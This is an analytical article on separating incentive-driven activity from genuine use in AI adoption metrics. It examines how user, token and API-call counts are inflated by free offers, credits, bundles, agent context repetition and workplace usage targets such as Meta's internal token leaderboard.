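# Separating incentive-driven activity from genuine use in AI adoption metrics

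## What counts as genuine use, and why forecasts depend on it

AI adoption metrics measure how many people and organisations use artificial intelligence and how heavily. Companies publish them in product announcements and investor presentations, statistical agencies collect them in surveys, and analysts use them to forecast revenue, data-centre construction and economic growth. Some of the activity they count happens only because of a temporary incentive, such as a company giving its product away for a year or an employer ranking staff by how much AI they use. A forecaster who carries today's count forward to 2030 assumes that this activity will continue after the incentives end.

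OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its September developer conference, puts the ChatGPT maker's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive. That count shows that OpenAI reaches a huge audience, but it is a weaker guide to revenue. OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, roughly one for every twelve weekly users, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) ended November at $50 billion, no higher than two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. A forecaster watching only the user count would have had no warning of this stall, which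 insiders attributed to customers not spending more.

An active user is a distinct account or device that used a service at least once in a given day, week or month (abbreviated DAU, WAU and MAU). Someone who asks one question a week counts as a weekly active user, so these counts don't measure how heavily anyone uses the product.

A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes and that providers bill by. In *I/O 2026*, the edited text of a speech, Google's chief executive reports that Google processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that (Pichai, 2026). He calls tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of adoption. Google's API, through which programs send requests to its models, handles about 19 billion tokens a minute. That is some 820 trillion a month, or about a quarter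 of the total. Most of the rest presumably comes from Google's own products, many of them free to the user.

A free tier is an ongoing level of service at no charge. A promotion is a temporary discount, trial, credit or cash reward, whether or not the company has announced when it will end. To find out what happens after a promotion ends, analysts follow a cohort, the group of users who started in the same period, and calculate cohort retention, the share still active a given time later.

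### Genuine use as a counterfactual

Genuine use is use that would occur at the price and reward expected to last. Incentive-driven activity is use that would not occur without a temporary subsidy, reward or target. Both definitions compare what people do now with what they would do on other terms. Write A(p, r) for the amount of activity at price p and reward r, with p₀ and r₀ for today's terms and p₁ and r₁ for the terms expected to last. Then:

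genuine use = A(p₁, r₁)

incentive-driven activity = A(p₀, r₀) − A(p₁, r₁)

A company can read A(p₀, r₀) off its own servers. It has to estimate A(p₁, r₁), and so does everyone else.

Suppose a student with a free year of a paid chatbot plan sends 40 messages a week, and would send 15 a week on the free tier after the year ends. Fifteen of her 40 messages are genuine use and 25 are incentive-driven, but she is a weekly active user both during the offer and after it. The distinction therefore applies to activity, and only sometimes to whole users. If every customer behaved like her, the end of the offer would cut the message count by more than half without changing the user count.

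A promotion may introduce people to a product that they go on to pay for. The offer caused that use but no longer sustains it, so the use counts as genuine once it would continue without the offer. The test is how much use would remain if the incentive were withdrawn today, given the habits users now have. A marketing department that wants to know whether the promotion repaid its cost needs to compare the results with what would have happened if the company had never made the offer.

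The same distinction applies to workplace pressure. If a firm builds an AI tool into its invoice processing, staff will have to use the tool for as long as that process lasts, so the use is genuine even if they don't enjoy it. A one-quarter contest for the heaviest user is a temporary reward, and some of the activity will probably stop when the contest ends.

### Real, lasting and valuable

People who dispute an adoption figure are often arguing about different things. Some doubt that the activity is real, in the sense that a separate person or organisation chose to do it. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, raises this doubt about Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, because an unknown number of its claimed 1 billion monthly users may have triggered it once by accident. Others accept that the activity is real but ask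 whether it would last without the incentive. An economist may want to know whether it creates value, meaning that it leaves somebody better off by more than it costs.

The answers can come apart within a single figure. Imagine a service that reports 100 weekly accounts:

| Accounts | What lies behind them | Real? | Would last? | Creates value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A reseller's software opened them to collect sign-up credits | No | No | No |
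| 30 | Students revise for exams on a free year and would leave when it ends | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 | Businesses pay list price for automated daily reports that nobody reads | Yes | Yes | No |
| 40 | Customers use the service on its lasting terms and benefit from it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Eighty accounts are real, 50 would last and 70 create value, but only 40 pass every test. The students benefit, but the company will never turn that benefit into subscriptions. The unread reports help no one, and the steady revenue they bring in could end once somebody notices the invoice.

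The right total depends on the forecast. Someone projecting revenue needs the 50, or however many of them bring in money. An economist estimating benefits needs the 70 for this year and the 40 for later years. An engineer planning next month's capacity must count all 100, because the reseller's software uses chips just as a paying customer does.

### A lasting free tier and a temporary free year

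For years, most people who use ChatGPT have not paid for it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* gives 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024 and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported over 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users. Even December's higher number of payers is only about 8% of September's weekly total. An analyst who treated free use as fake would exclude more than nine-tenths of users.

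Free use can be genuine, because somebody other than the user can pay for it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes the free tier as "advertising-supported" and gives that as one reason why over a billion people a week can use the chatbot. If advertisers cover the cost, a price of zero can last indefinitely, as it has for web search and email, and use at that price is genuine by definition. Some of this use is also clearly useful. In a US poll that Epoch AI ran for its 2025 article on the drivers of adoption, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work. Only about 18% said that their job gave them access to a chatbot, and another 18% were unsure. Epoch AI infers that many workers are using free tiers or personal subscriptions on their own initiative, and nothing in the poll suggests that employers reward them for it.

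A free year of a paid plan also costs the user nothing, but only for that year. After that, the lasting terms are the plan's normal price or, for those who decline to pay it, the free tier. An analyst who sees two people using a chatbot at no charge cannot tell from the price alone which of them will still be using it in eighteen months.

A free tier that is considered lasting may also not last. ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue was $2 billion before the holiday shopping period and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure is a full-year projection from an unusually busy period. Across 1.2 billion weekly users, these rates equal about $1.70 to $2.50 per user per year. Huxiu reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. That sum covers far more than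 free users, but it means investors are still funding a good part of the company's spending.

A company in that position could make its free tier worse without ever charging for it, by showing more advertisements, lowering the message limits or switching free users to a cheaper model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that free users mostly had either models well short of the best or tight limits on the good ones. So the "price expected to last" has to include the limits and advertising as well as the fee, and an analyst has to forecast all three.

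### How adoption figures reach forecasts

Revenue forecasts depend most directly on how much use is genuine. OpenAI has told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), assuming its products reach 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. The projection implies about $36 of advertising revenue per weekly user per year, roughly 15 to 20 times the present level. User growth would therefore only slightly more than double revenue, and the rest of the increase has to come from earning more on each user. If a tenth of the 2.75 billion users had come for a temporary offer and left when it ended, OpenAI would lose $10 billion in annual revenue at that average rate. The loss would probably be smaller, since people who leave tend to have been light users who saw few advertisements.

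Token counts also inform plans for data centres. Pichai links the scale of Google's use to capital spending of approximately $190 billion in 2026, up from $31 billion in 2022. Fortune (2026), covering the same conference, notes that this spending worries some Wall Street investors. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. A request uses the same electricity and chips this year, whatever the reason for sending it. But data centres stand for decades, and a planner who extrapolates from a month when giveaways inflated use will build too much.

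Other people's estimates can also depend on one company's headline figure. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate worldwide consumption at roughly 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month, starting from Google's disclosed 3.2 quadrillion and allowing for the other major providers. Google's figure makes up between 46% and 64% of that total, so any problem with its count directly affects the world estimate.

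Forecasts of productivity and GDP take the most steps to derive from adoption data. In the simplest version, an economist estimates what share of work involves AI, multiplies it by the saving on each piece of work, and projects the share forward. Epoch AI gives an example of the last step. Data from Ramp, a corporate card company, suggested in 2025 that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI, and an S-shaped curve fitted to the data, which Epoch AI calls naive, reached about 80% by 2028. A business on a heavily discounted first contract counts the same in such a curve as one that has renewed at full price. Incentives can also distort the estimated saving per task. If staff pad their usage to meet a target, the average use saves less time than a study of willing users would suggest.

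Borri and colleagues link AI usage to the economy through stock prices. They use records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than four hundred models, and combine weekly growth in tokens, dollars spent and active users into one index. They then measure how closely each listed firm's share price moves with the index and use employment data to convert the results into exposures for occupations. Occupations that rely more on interaction and communication have more positive exposures. The data cover only paid requests, so they exclude free use, whether permanent or temporary. But payment does not guarantee that use is genuine, because an employer can pay for requests that an employee makes only to hit a target.

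### Evidence from platforms and crypto, and the order of the checks

Large AI promotions are recent, and outsiders can seldom track the people who took them up. Two older fields provide more evidence. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms spent years paying for activity with coupons and bonuses, and researchers have compared how customers and drivers behaved with and without them. Crypto projects have given away crypto tokens (tradable digital assets, unrelated to language-model tokens) in "airdrops", often to accounts that meet an activity requirement. Public blockchains record each account's transactions, so anyone can check what those accounts did after the payout.

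Use probably falls more steeply after a crypto airdrop than after an AI giveaway. Someone who trades on an exchange to qualify for an airdrop may have no interest in the exchange, while a person with a free chatbot subscription usually wants at least some of the answers. Drop-offs after airdrops are therefore more useful as a pessimistic bound for AI products than as a direct estimate.

To correct an adoption figure, an analyst first establishes what the unit counts and who pays for the activity. The analyst then removes fake and duplicate accounts before estimating how much activity a discount caused, because a thousand accounts controlled by one person can look like a thousand customers responding to an offer. That estimate can be compared with the use that remained after earlier giveaways ended and with retention in the service's own cohorts. Next, the analyst weights the remaining use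 by the money paid for it. The most important test for a forecaster is whether any of these corrected measures predicts later revenue or economic effects better than the headline figure did.

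## What user, token and API-call figures count

An adoption figure can rise or fall sharply even when nobody is responding to an incentive. If a company adds an AI feature to a product that people already use, its count of AI users can jump overnight. If it switches to a model that reasons for longer before answering, its token count climbs even though customers ask the same questions. An analyst has to rule out causes like these before attributing a rise or fall to a discount or reward.

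### Accounts, devices and people

Companies count accounts or devices because they cannot observe people directly. Someone with separate work and personal accounts counts as two users, and a family sharing one login counts as one. A service that allows use without signing in has to recognise visitors by their browser or device, so one person with a phone and a laptop may count as two users, and as a third after clearing the browser's stored data. These miscounts arise from ordinary use, unlike those caused by people opening extra accounts to collect rewards.

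Adding several companies' totals makes the double counting worse. A person who uses both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app is counted by both companies. Borri and colleagues find that seven in ten accounts on OpenRouter use models from at least two providers, though OpenRouter attracts developers, who have more reason than most people to try several. National statistics can avoid the problem by counting people. China had over 700 million users of generative AI in the first half of 2026, more than half its population, according to a report by the country's internet information centre that the technology site IT Home cites in *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026).

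User counts also depend on the length of the counting window. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 use it every day, 300 use it once a week and 600 use it once a month, spread evenly over the days. About 163 people use it on an average day, 540 in an average week and all 1,000 over the month. A company could truthfully publish any of the three numbers. If the 300 weekly users began using the chatbot every day, the daily count would rise to 420, while the monthly count would stay at 1,000.

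OpenAI publishes a weekly user count and Google a monthly one. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Its lead is probably larger than the difference of about a fifth between these figures, because some of Gemini's monthly users do not open the app in a given week.

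### AI inside products people already use

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In the third quarter of 2025, they had over 2 billion users and the Gemini app had 650 million a month, according to moomoo's *Alphabet Q3 2025 earnings conference call* (2025), an AI-generated summary on an investment platform. People have to open the Gemini app, but they get an AI Overview when Google puts one on their search results. Google could increase the number of people who see one by showing summaries on more searches.

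This use is not incentive-driven, because nobody receives a reward for it, and it will last as long as Google keeps the feature. But the 2 billion figure mostly measures how many people use Google Search, and it is poor evidence that any of them would seek out an AI product or pay for one.

Google also offers AI Mode, a conversational form of search. Queries there are about three times as long as traditional searches (Kanchwala, *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*), which suggests that people use it for something different. A count of AI Mode users would therefore be better evidence that people chose to use AI. That count may become harder to obtain, since Google's chief executive now describes AI Overviews and AI Mode together as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Office software raises the same difficulty. If a word processor summarises every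 document on opening, its maker can count everyone who opens a document as an AI user. A stricter count would include only people who requested a summary by typing or clicking a button.

### What goes into a token count

A model's provider meters several streams of tokens, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining tokens*, sets out:

- Input tokens cover everything that the model receives, including standing instructions from the developer, descriptions of available tools, retrieved documents and the conversation so far.
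- Output tokens cover what the model writes. Reasoning models also produce internal working, which the provider bills at the output rate but often never shows to the customer.
- Cached input tokens are text that the provider has already processed and stored, so that it can reuse the work when the same text arrives again.

Token totals can differ by a factor of ten depending on which tokens a company counts. Suppose a user asks a 15-token question. The application adds 2,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation, and the model generates 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 300-token answer. A company that counts only visible output records 300 tokens. Including the hidden reasoning brings the total to 1,300, and counting the input as well brings it to 3,315.

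Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, which attempts a world budget of token supply and demand, note that some companies' figures count only output tokens, while others count all tokens processed. OpenAI said in February 2024 that it was generating about 100 billion words a day, which the paper converts to about 130 billion output tokens. Google reports tokens processed, so comparing the two companies' figures would not show which had more use. A total of tokens "processed" also may or may not include text that the provider read from a cache.

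Token counts also depend on the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. Most developers build one by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, so common words become one token and rare words stay in pieces. A token averages about four characters of English. OpenAI's vocabularies grew from 50,257 entries for GPT-2 to about 100,000 for the GPT-4 generation and then about 200,000, and the last increase noticeably reduced the number of tokens needed for text in languages other than English. A company that makes such a change will report fewer tokens for the same conversations.

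Better models can also lower token counts. Google claims that Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, uses 17% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on one set of benchmarks and up to 65% fewer on a coding benchmark. If customers kept giving it the same work, their token use would fall.

### Agents and repeated text

An agent is a program that has a model carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In the usual design the model does not remember earlier steps, so the agent sends the whole history again each time. If the first request contains C tokens, each step adds d tokens to the history and the task takes n steps, then:

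total input = nC + d × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 30 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return the rest. The formula gives 1.17 million input tokens, and the model writes another 15,000. The task involves only about 68,500 tokens of distinct text, but the count is 17 times larger because the model receives the earlier material again at each step. The formula's second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 60-step task would use about 3.5 times as much input as a 30-step one.

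Caching makes the repeated input cheaper but doesn't reduce the token count. In this example, about 94% of the input could come from a cache. At Anthropic's August 2026 list prices for Claude Opus 5, reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal $5 per million input tokens, and storing it for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal rate. If each step follows the last within five minutes, caching would cut the task's cost from about $6.20 to about $1.35, but the token count would still be 1.185 million.

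The best public evidence on how far agents have changed token counts comes from the OpenRouter records that Borri and colleagues used. The records cover 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026. They list the number of requests, input and output tokens, and dollar cost for each user, model and day. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens and warn that its users are probably more technically sophisticated than most.

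In these records, agentic requests grew from almost none of the tokens in 2024 to roughly half by April 2026, while their share of spending rose more slowly. Cached text also grew to between two-fifths and half of all tokens, and reasoning tokens increased more gradually. These categories can overlap, since an agent's request may consist largely of cached text. "Agentic" here means any request in which the model calls an external tool, so a chatbot that looks up one web page would qualify.

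Agents still explain only a small part of OpenRouter's growth. Its weekly tokens rose nearly 1,400-fold, from 11.4 billion in the first week of the records to 15.6 trillion in the last. If half of the final total was agentic, the rest grew almost 700-fold. Much of that increase must come from a small company gaining customers, so forecasters should not treat it as the growth rate of AI use in general.

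OpenRouter also publishes rankings of the most-used models, which journalists often cite. In May 2026 the service was handling about 100 trillion tokens a month. In the week of 23–29 November it handled 252 trillion, a rate of about 1,080 trillion a month, according to *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). One DeepSeek model accounted for 100 trillion tokens that week, about as much as the whole service was handling per month in May.

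The article calls the 252 trillion a global total, although it covers only OpenRouter's traffic. Its headline finding, that Chinese models had 11.9 times the usage of American ones, comes from dividing 166 trillion tokens by 14 trillion. Those sums cover only models in the published ranking, leaving out about 72 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of the week's traffic. The previous week's ranking also included an Nvidia model with "(free)" in its name. A free offer could therefore push a model up the public ranking without affecting the economists' data, which cover only paid requests.

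### What an API call counts

An API call is one request that a program sends to a model. Servers log each call, which makes calls a convenient measure of activity, but programmers decide how many calls a piece of work takes. A single instruction to an agent can trigger several, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). The coding agent described above made 30 calls for one request from its user.

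Programs also retry failed calls. If a share f of calls fail at random and the program repeats each one until it succeeds, a job takes 1/(1 − f) calls on average. A thousand jobs generate about 1,111 calls at a failure rate of 10%, and 2,000 at 50%. A company that counts attempts would report more activity on the day its service was least reliable. Counting only successful calls removes this effect.

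Automated loops can produce large totals with little human involvement. A script that asks a model once a minute whether any new email is urgent makes 43,200 calls in a 30-day month. The owner may find this worth paying for, so the calls can be genuine use, but their number is a bad guide to how many people depend on the service. Employees trying to meet a workplace usage target can set up similar loops, and an analyst could not tell their calls from useful ones using the log alone.

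Batching, by contrast, lowers call and token counts. Suppose a shop classifies 10,000 customer reviews of 100 tokens each, using 200-token instructions. Sending the reviews one at a time requires 10,000 calls and 3 million input tokens. Sending them in groups of 50 requires 200 calls and 1.04 million input tokens, because the instructions are sent only once per group. Calls fall by 98% and input tokens by about 65%, but the shop gets the same classified reviews. Some providers also accept a file containing thousands of requests, which they may log as one upload or as thousands of calls.

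### Splitting token growth into its parts

For any service, the three units fit together in an identity:

tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so that each factor's contribution to growth can be compared with the others. Suppose a company's tokens grow tenfold in a year while its users grow by half. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303 and that of 1.5 is 0.405, so new users account for 0.405/2.303, or 18%, of the growth. The other 82% comes from the average user consuming 6.7 times as many tokens. If the company also discloses that requests per user doubled, the analyst can complete the split:

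| Factor | Growth | Logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | × 1.5 | 0.405 | 18% |
| Requests per user | × 2 | 0.693 | 30% |
| Tokens per request | × 3.33 | 1.204 | 52% |
| Tokens | × 10 | 2.303 | 100% |

More than half of this growth comes from longer requests. Customers might be giving the model bigger tasks, or the company might have turned on hidden reasoning by default. The split narrows the search for a cause, but the analyst still has to find out what changed. If the company reported only the tenfold rise, outsiders couldn't tell how much of it came from longer requests.

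The identity holds only if all the figures cover the same service. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the Gemini app's monthly users grew by a little over half, and the tokens passing through Google's API grew about 4.6-fold. The API serves other companies' programs, and most people who use those programs never open the Gemini app. Putting both figures into the formula would therefore wrongly suggest that each user had tripled their consumption.

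Averages can also mislead. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports in its investor presentation that more than 8.5 million developers build with its models and that over 375 cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous twelve months. If one such customer doubled its use, the average across that customer and thousands of small developers could rise noticeably, even if the small developers' use had not changed.

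### Google's two token series

Google publishes one token figure for all its products and another for its API. Litowitz and colleagues report that the total for all products was about 980 trillion a month in mid-2025. That was twice the figure for spring 2025, and by May 2026 the total had more than tripled to 3.2 quadrillion a month. Putting AI into more of Google's own products raises this total directly.

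The API series comes closer to measuring outside demand, since developers have to choose to connect their software to Google's models. It was 7 billion tokens a minute in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and over 10 billion on the next quarter's call, as quoted in *Google's 52x AI Growth* (Tunguz, 2026). It then reached about 19 billion in May 2026 and nearly 32 billion in October, with a 40% rise in the final three months. But the earlier calls specified direct API use, which the passage Tunguz quotes attributes to "our customers". The May presentation refers only to what "our model APIs" process. If the newer phrase also covers requests from Google's own teams, part of the increase would come from a wider definition.

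### China's official total

The National Data Administration, the Chinese agency responsible for data policy, publishes a national figure for daily token consumption. According to *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026), consumption was 100 billion tokens a day at the beginning of 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026. A page from the Fujian Provincial Government (2026) puts it at just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025, so consumption grew about tenfold in 2024 and nearly a hundredfold in 2025. The measure counts tokens, although English-language reports sometimes translate it as "token calls".

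Two later figures for June 2026 contradict each other. State television put consumption at over 500 trillion tokens a day, according to 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, an August article in the newspaper Securities Times. At the end of October, a research institute under the industry ministry put June's daily consumption at over 175 trillion, according to the IT之家 article that also gave the number of users. The lower figure implies growth of about 25% since March, and the higher one more than 250%. Neither report explains the gap. State television still gave 500 trillion as the latest figure on 17 November, according to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), a brief from the business news service Yicai.

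Different counting rules could produce a gap of this size. Cached text made up more than nine-tenths of the coding agent's input, so a count that excluded it would be many times smaller than one that included it. An official account of the March figure mentions the text users type, the text models generate and the images models recognise (环球网's *词元消耗量成AI产业发展“晴雨表” 新型商业逻辑正加速演进*), but does not specify whether cached text and hidden reasoning are counted. The same article quotes a government adviser who equates 140 trillion tokens with 1,000 trillion Chinese words, or about seven words per token, although the article describes a token as a single character, word or symbol.

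Speakers at an industry fair in Guiyang, China, including a vice-president of the technology company Ant Group, said that token volume is not the same as business value and that standards for measuring and pricing tokens are not yet uniform, according to *“词元”何以成数博会热词* by 向 and 高 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. The head of China's National Data Administration promised on 20 November to improve the standards for metering and billing, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026).

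Dividing the national total by the number of users gives a rough idea of who consumes the tokens. With 700 million users, the two June figures work out at 250,000 and about 710,000 tokens per person per day. The average person speaks only about 16,000 words a day, according to earlier research cited by Litowitz and colleagues. The Xinhua report mentions a hotel whose automated systems, which adjust room prices among other tasks, can use several hundred thousand tokens a day. Since the average per person is about as high as the hotel's use, most of the tokens must come from software processing long documents and repeated context.

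The table puts the latest figures from each series on a common monthly scale.

| Series | Published figure | Date | Trillions of tokens per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month | May 2026 | 3,200 |
| Google, API only | Nearly 32 billion a minute | October 2026 | 1,380 |
| China, National Data Administration | Over 140 trillion a day | March 2026 | 4,200 |
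| China, industry ministry institute | Over 175 trillion a day | June 2026 | 5,250 |
| China, state television | Over 500 trillion a day | June 2026 | 15,000 |
| OpenRouter | 252 trillion a week | November 2026 | 1,080 |

Adding the rows would count some tokens more than once. For example, when a developer uses Gemini through OpenRouter, the same tokens can appear in OpenRouter's total and both of Google's.

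Google's May figure and China's March figure in the table add up to 7.4 quadrillion tokens a month, before counting OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else. That is more than the 5 to 7 quadrillion that Borri and colleagues estimate the whole world consumed each month in the spring of 2026. Either their estimate is too low or the Chinese total includes tokens that they would not count. If the Google and Chinese figures are both right and overlap little, OpenRouter's share of world use in May was below 1.4%, compared with the economists' estimate of 2%. If state television's June figure is right, China alone was using more than twice the economists' estimate for the whole world.

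## Finding who pays for the activity, from free tiers to workplace targets

Once analysts know what a figure counts, they can ask who pays for the activity. A student on a free plan, a start-up spending credits from a cloud company and an engineer trying to climb an office ranking can all send a model requests that look the same in the provider's logs. But advertisers or investors pay for the student's request, the cloud company pays for the start-up's, and the employer pays for the engineer's. These payers may stop paying at different times and for different reasons.

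The table lists the main incentives, the metric each raises most, and the pattern an analyst with access to the records might find.

| Incentive | Who pays | Figure it raises most | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing free tier | Advertisers, paying subscribers or investors | Active users | Many light accounts with no payments; use stops at the free limit |
| Time-limited discount or trial | The provider | New accounts and subscribers | Sign-ups jump at launch; cancellations cluster when the offer ends |
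| Flat-rate plan | Light subscribers, sometimes investors | Tokens | A few subscribers account for much of the use and often reach their limits |
| Cloud and start-up credits | The cloud company or model provider | API calls and tokens | Credits offset the charges; use drops when the balance runs out |
| Bundle with a phone or office contract | The phone company or employer, through a larger contract | Subscribers or seats | Far more people have access than use it |
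| Cash reward | The provider's marketing budget | Whatever action earns the reward | Activity clusters just above the qualifying level |
| Employer target | The employer | Tokens and spending | Spending clusters just above the minimum; output does not rise with it |

These patterns are clues, and each can have an innocent explanation. For example, staff may use more tokens at the end of a month because a project is due. Most of them are also visible only in the distribution of use across accounts, which companies rarely publish.

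### The subsidy rate

The subsidy rate measures how far the price paid falls short of a stated baseline:

subsidy rate = 1 − price paid / baseline

The subsidy rate can be measured against either the list price of the use or the cost of serving it. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for use that would cost $100 at the provider's API list price and costs the provider $40 to serve. The subsidy rate is 1 − 20/100 = 80% against list price and 1 − 20/40 = 50% against serving cost.

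The rate against list price helps an analyst judge how the subscriber might react to paying by the token, since the same use would cost five times as much. The rate against serving cost shows whether the provider, which loses $20 a month here, can afford to continue. If better chips cut the serving cost to $15, the provider would make $5 a month and the rate against serving cost would be −33%, while the rate against list price would still be 80%. A large discount from list price therefore doesn't prove that investors are funding the use.

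Outsiders can often work out the first rate from public prices, but they need to know the provider's costs to work out the second. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, an assessment by the market research firm Forrester, describes AI usage as "still partially subsidized" and predicts that the subsidy will not survive investors' scrutiny. Without a rate and a baseline, a forecaster cannot tell how far prices would have to rise.

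### Paying shares and cheaper plans

The share of ChatGPT users who pay has risen over the past year. In November 2025, about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users were on paid tiers, including business users, according to reporting cited in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads Consumer AI Use as OpenAI Pushes New Paid Tiers*. By February 2026, the share was about 6.6%, counting consumer subscribers and the 9 million paying business users that Search Engine Land reported. By December, it had passed 8%.

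OpenAI's goal for 2030 was for 8.5% of an estimated 2.6 billion users to be paying. It has almost reached that percentage four years early, if it counts payers in the same way, yet its annualised revenue did not grow between September and November. One possible reason is that the paying share counts every plan equally. In early 2026 OpenAI introduced an $8 plan in the US, where the cheapest had cost $20 and the most expensive cost $200. A person who moves from the $20 plan to the $8 plan still counts as a paying user but brings in 60% less.

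### Flat-rate plans and metered billing

On a flat-rate plan, an extra request costs the subscriber nothing until they reach a usage limit. Heavy users can therefore receive far more than their fees cover, but other subscribers' fees may make up the difference.

Suppose ten people each pay $20 a month. Nine each use $15 worth at list price, which costs the provider $6 to serve, and the tenth is the heavy user from the earlier example. The provider collects $200 and spends $94, so it makes a profit despite losing $20 on the tenth subscriber, who accounts for 43% of the use measured at list price. The plan can continue on these terms indefinitely, in which case even the heavy user's activity is genuine. But if five of the ten used it that heavily, the provider would spend $230 and lose money.

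Coding agents make that outcome more likely because they can keep working while their owner sleeps. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Anthropic and GitHub Copilot were starting to limit less profitable individual users in April 2026. They needed the capacity for business customers, whose spending had often grown tenfold in a few months. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes a shift towards usage-based billing at Anthropic and expects subscriptions to disappear. The analyst doubts that outsiders can tell whether usage-based revenue will recur.

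Moving to metered billing can reduce token use while raising revenue. If the $20 subscriber had to pay list price and cut back from $100 worth of use to $35 worth, tokens would fall by 65% and revenue would rise by 75%. The provider would go from losing $20 a month to making $21. By the definition used here, 35% of the original use was genuine, assuming the metered price lasts.

Anthropic's stock market filing suggests that many office workers would not need to cut back much. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who do not write code average under $75 a month. However, 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000.

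### Credits, bundles and cash rewards

Cloud companies and model providers give start-ups credits that work like prepaid balances. A start-up with $100,000 of credits that uses $10,000 worth a month pays nothing for ten months. It may then start paying, switch to another company's credits or close. Depending on the contract, a cloud company may pay a model's developer for use that the start-up covers with credits. The developer would then report real revenue from use that cost the start-up nothing. To find such cases, an analyst needs to know how much of each invoice the customer paid in cash.

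When seats (licences for individual employees) are sold in bundles, an employer can pay for some that nobody uses. If an employer buys 1,000 seats at $30 a month each and staff use only 400, the seat count is 2.5 times the number of users, and the employer pays $75 a month per active user. The vendor does receive $30,000 a month, but the employer may renew only 400 seats when the contract ends.

Much of the public evidence concerns light use, so idle seats are likely, but it doesn't measure them. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, draws on conversations with more than 50 companies. At many of them, most employees came nowhere near their spending limits. The report also cites data from the corporate card company Ramp, whose median customer spends $136 per employee on AI a year. That would buy $20-a-month subscriptions for little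 more than half the staff. In *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026), David Martin of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group says many companies "just gave AI to everyone, regardless of position", and he expects them to become more selective.

Bundled tools can also gain activity because other tools have become expensive. Employees at companies with a Microsoft 365 Enterprise subscription can use the standard Copilot chatbot without limit. Huang and colleagues found that some draft ideas in Copilot first to save their metered budget for Claude or OpenAI's Codex. If their employers raised those budgets, Copilot's activity could fall without any change to Copilot.

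Cash rewards attract people to whatever action earns the money, such as installing an app or inviting a friend. Like free trials, they also give people a reason to open several accounts. AI companies have used rewards and phone bundles on a large scale in China and India.

### Meta's token ranking

Tokenmaxxing means using more tokens than the work needs in order to score well on a usage target or ranking. In the best-known case, employees at Meta were competing to become a "Token Legend", as Jyoti Mann reported in The Information in April 2026. An employee had built a ranking, named "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude, that drew on usage data for more than 85,000 staff and listed the top 250 users.

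The widely repeated total also comes from Mann's reporting. The Information's summary of her follow-up article puts it at over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and Gergely, citing the same outlet, gives 60.2 trillion. That averages about 700 million tokens per employee and is roughly 1% of what Borri and colleagues estimate the whole world used in a month. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), the top user consumed 281 billion tokens. That is around 108,000 tokens per second for a month, a rate that only a large number of agents working in parallel could reach.

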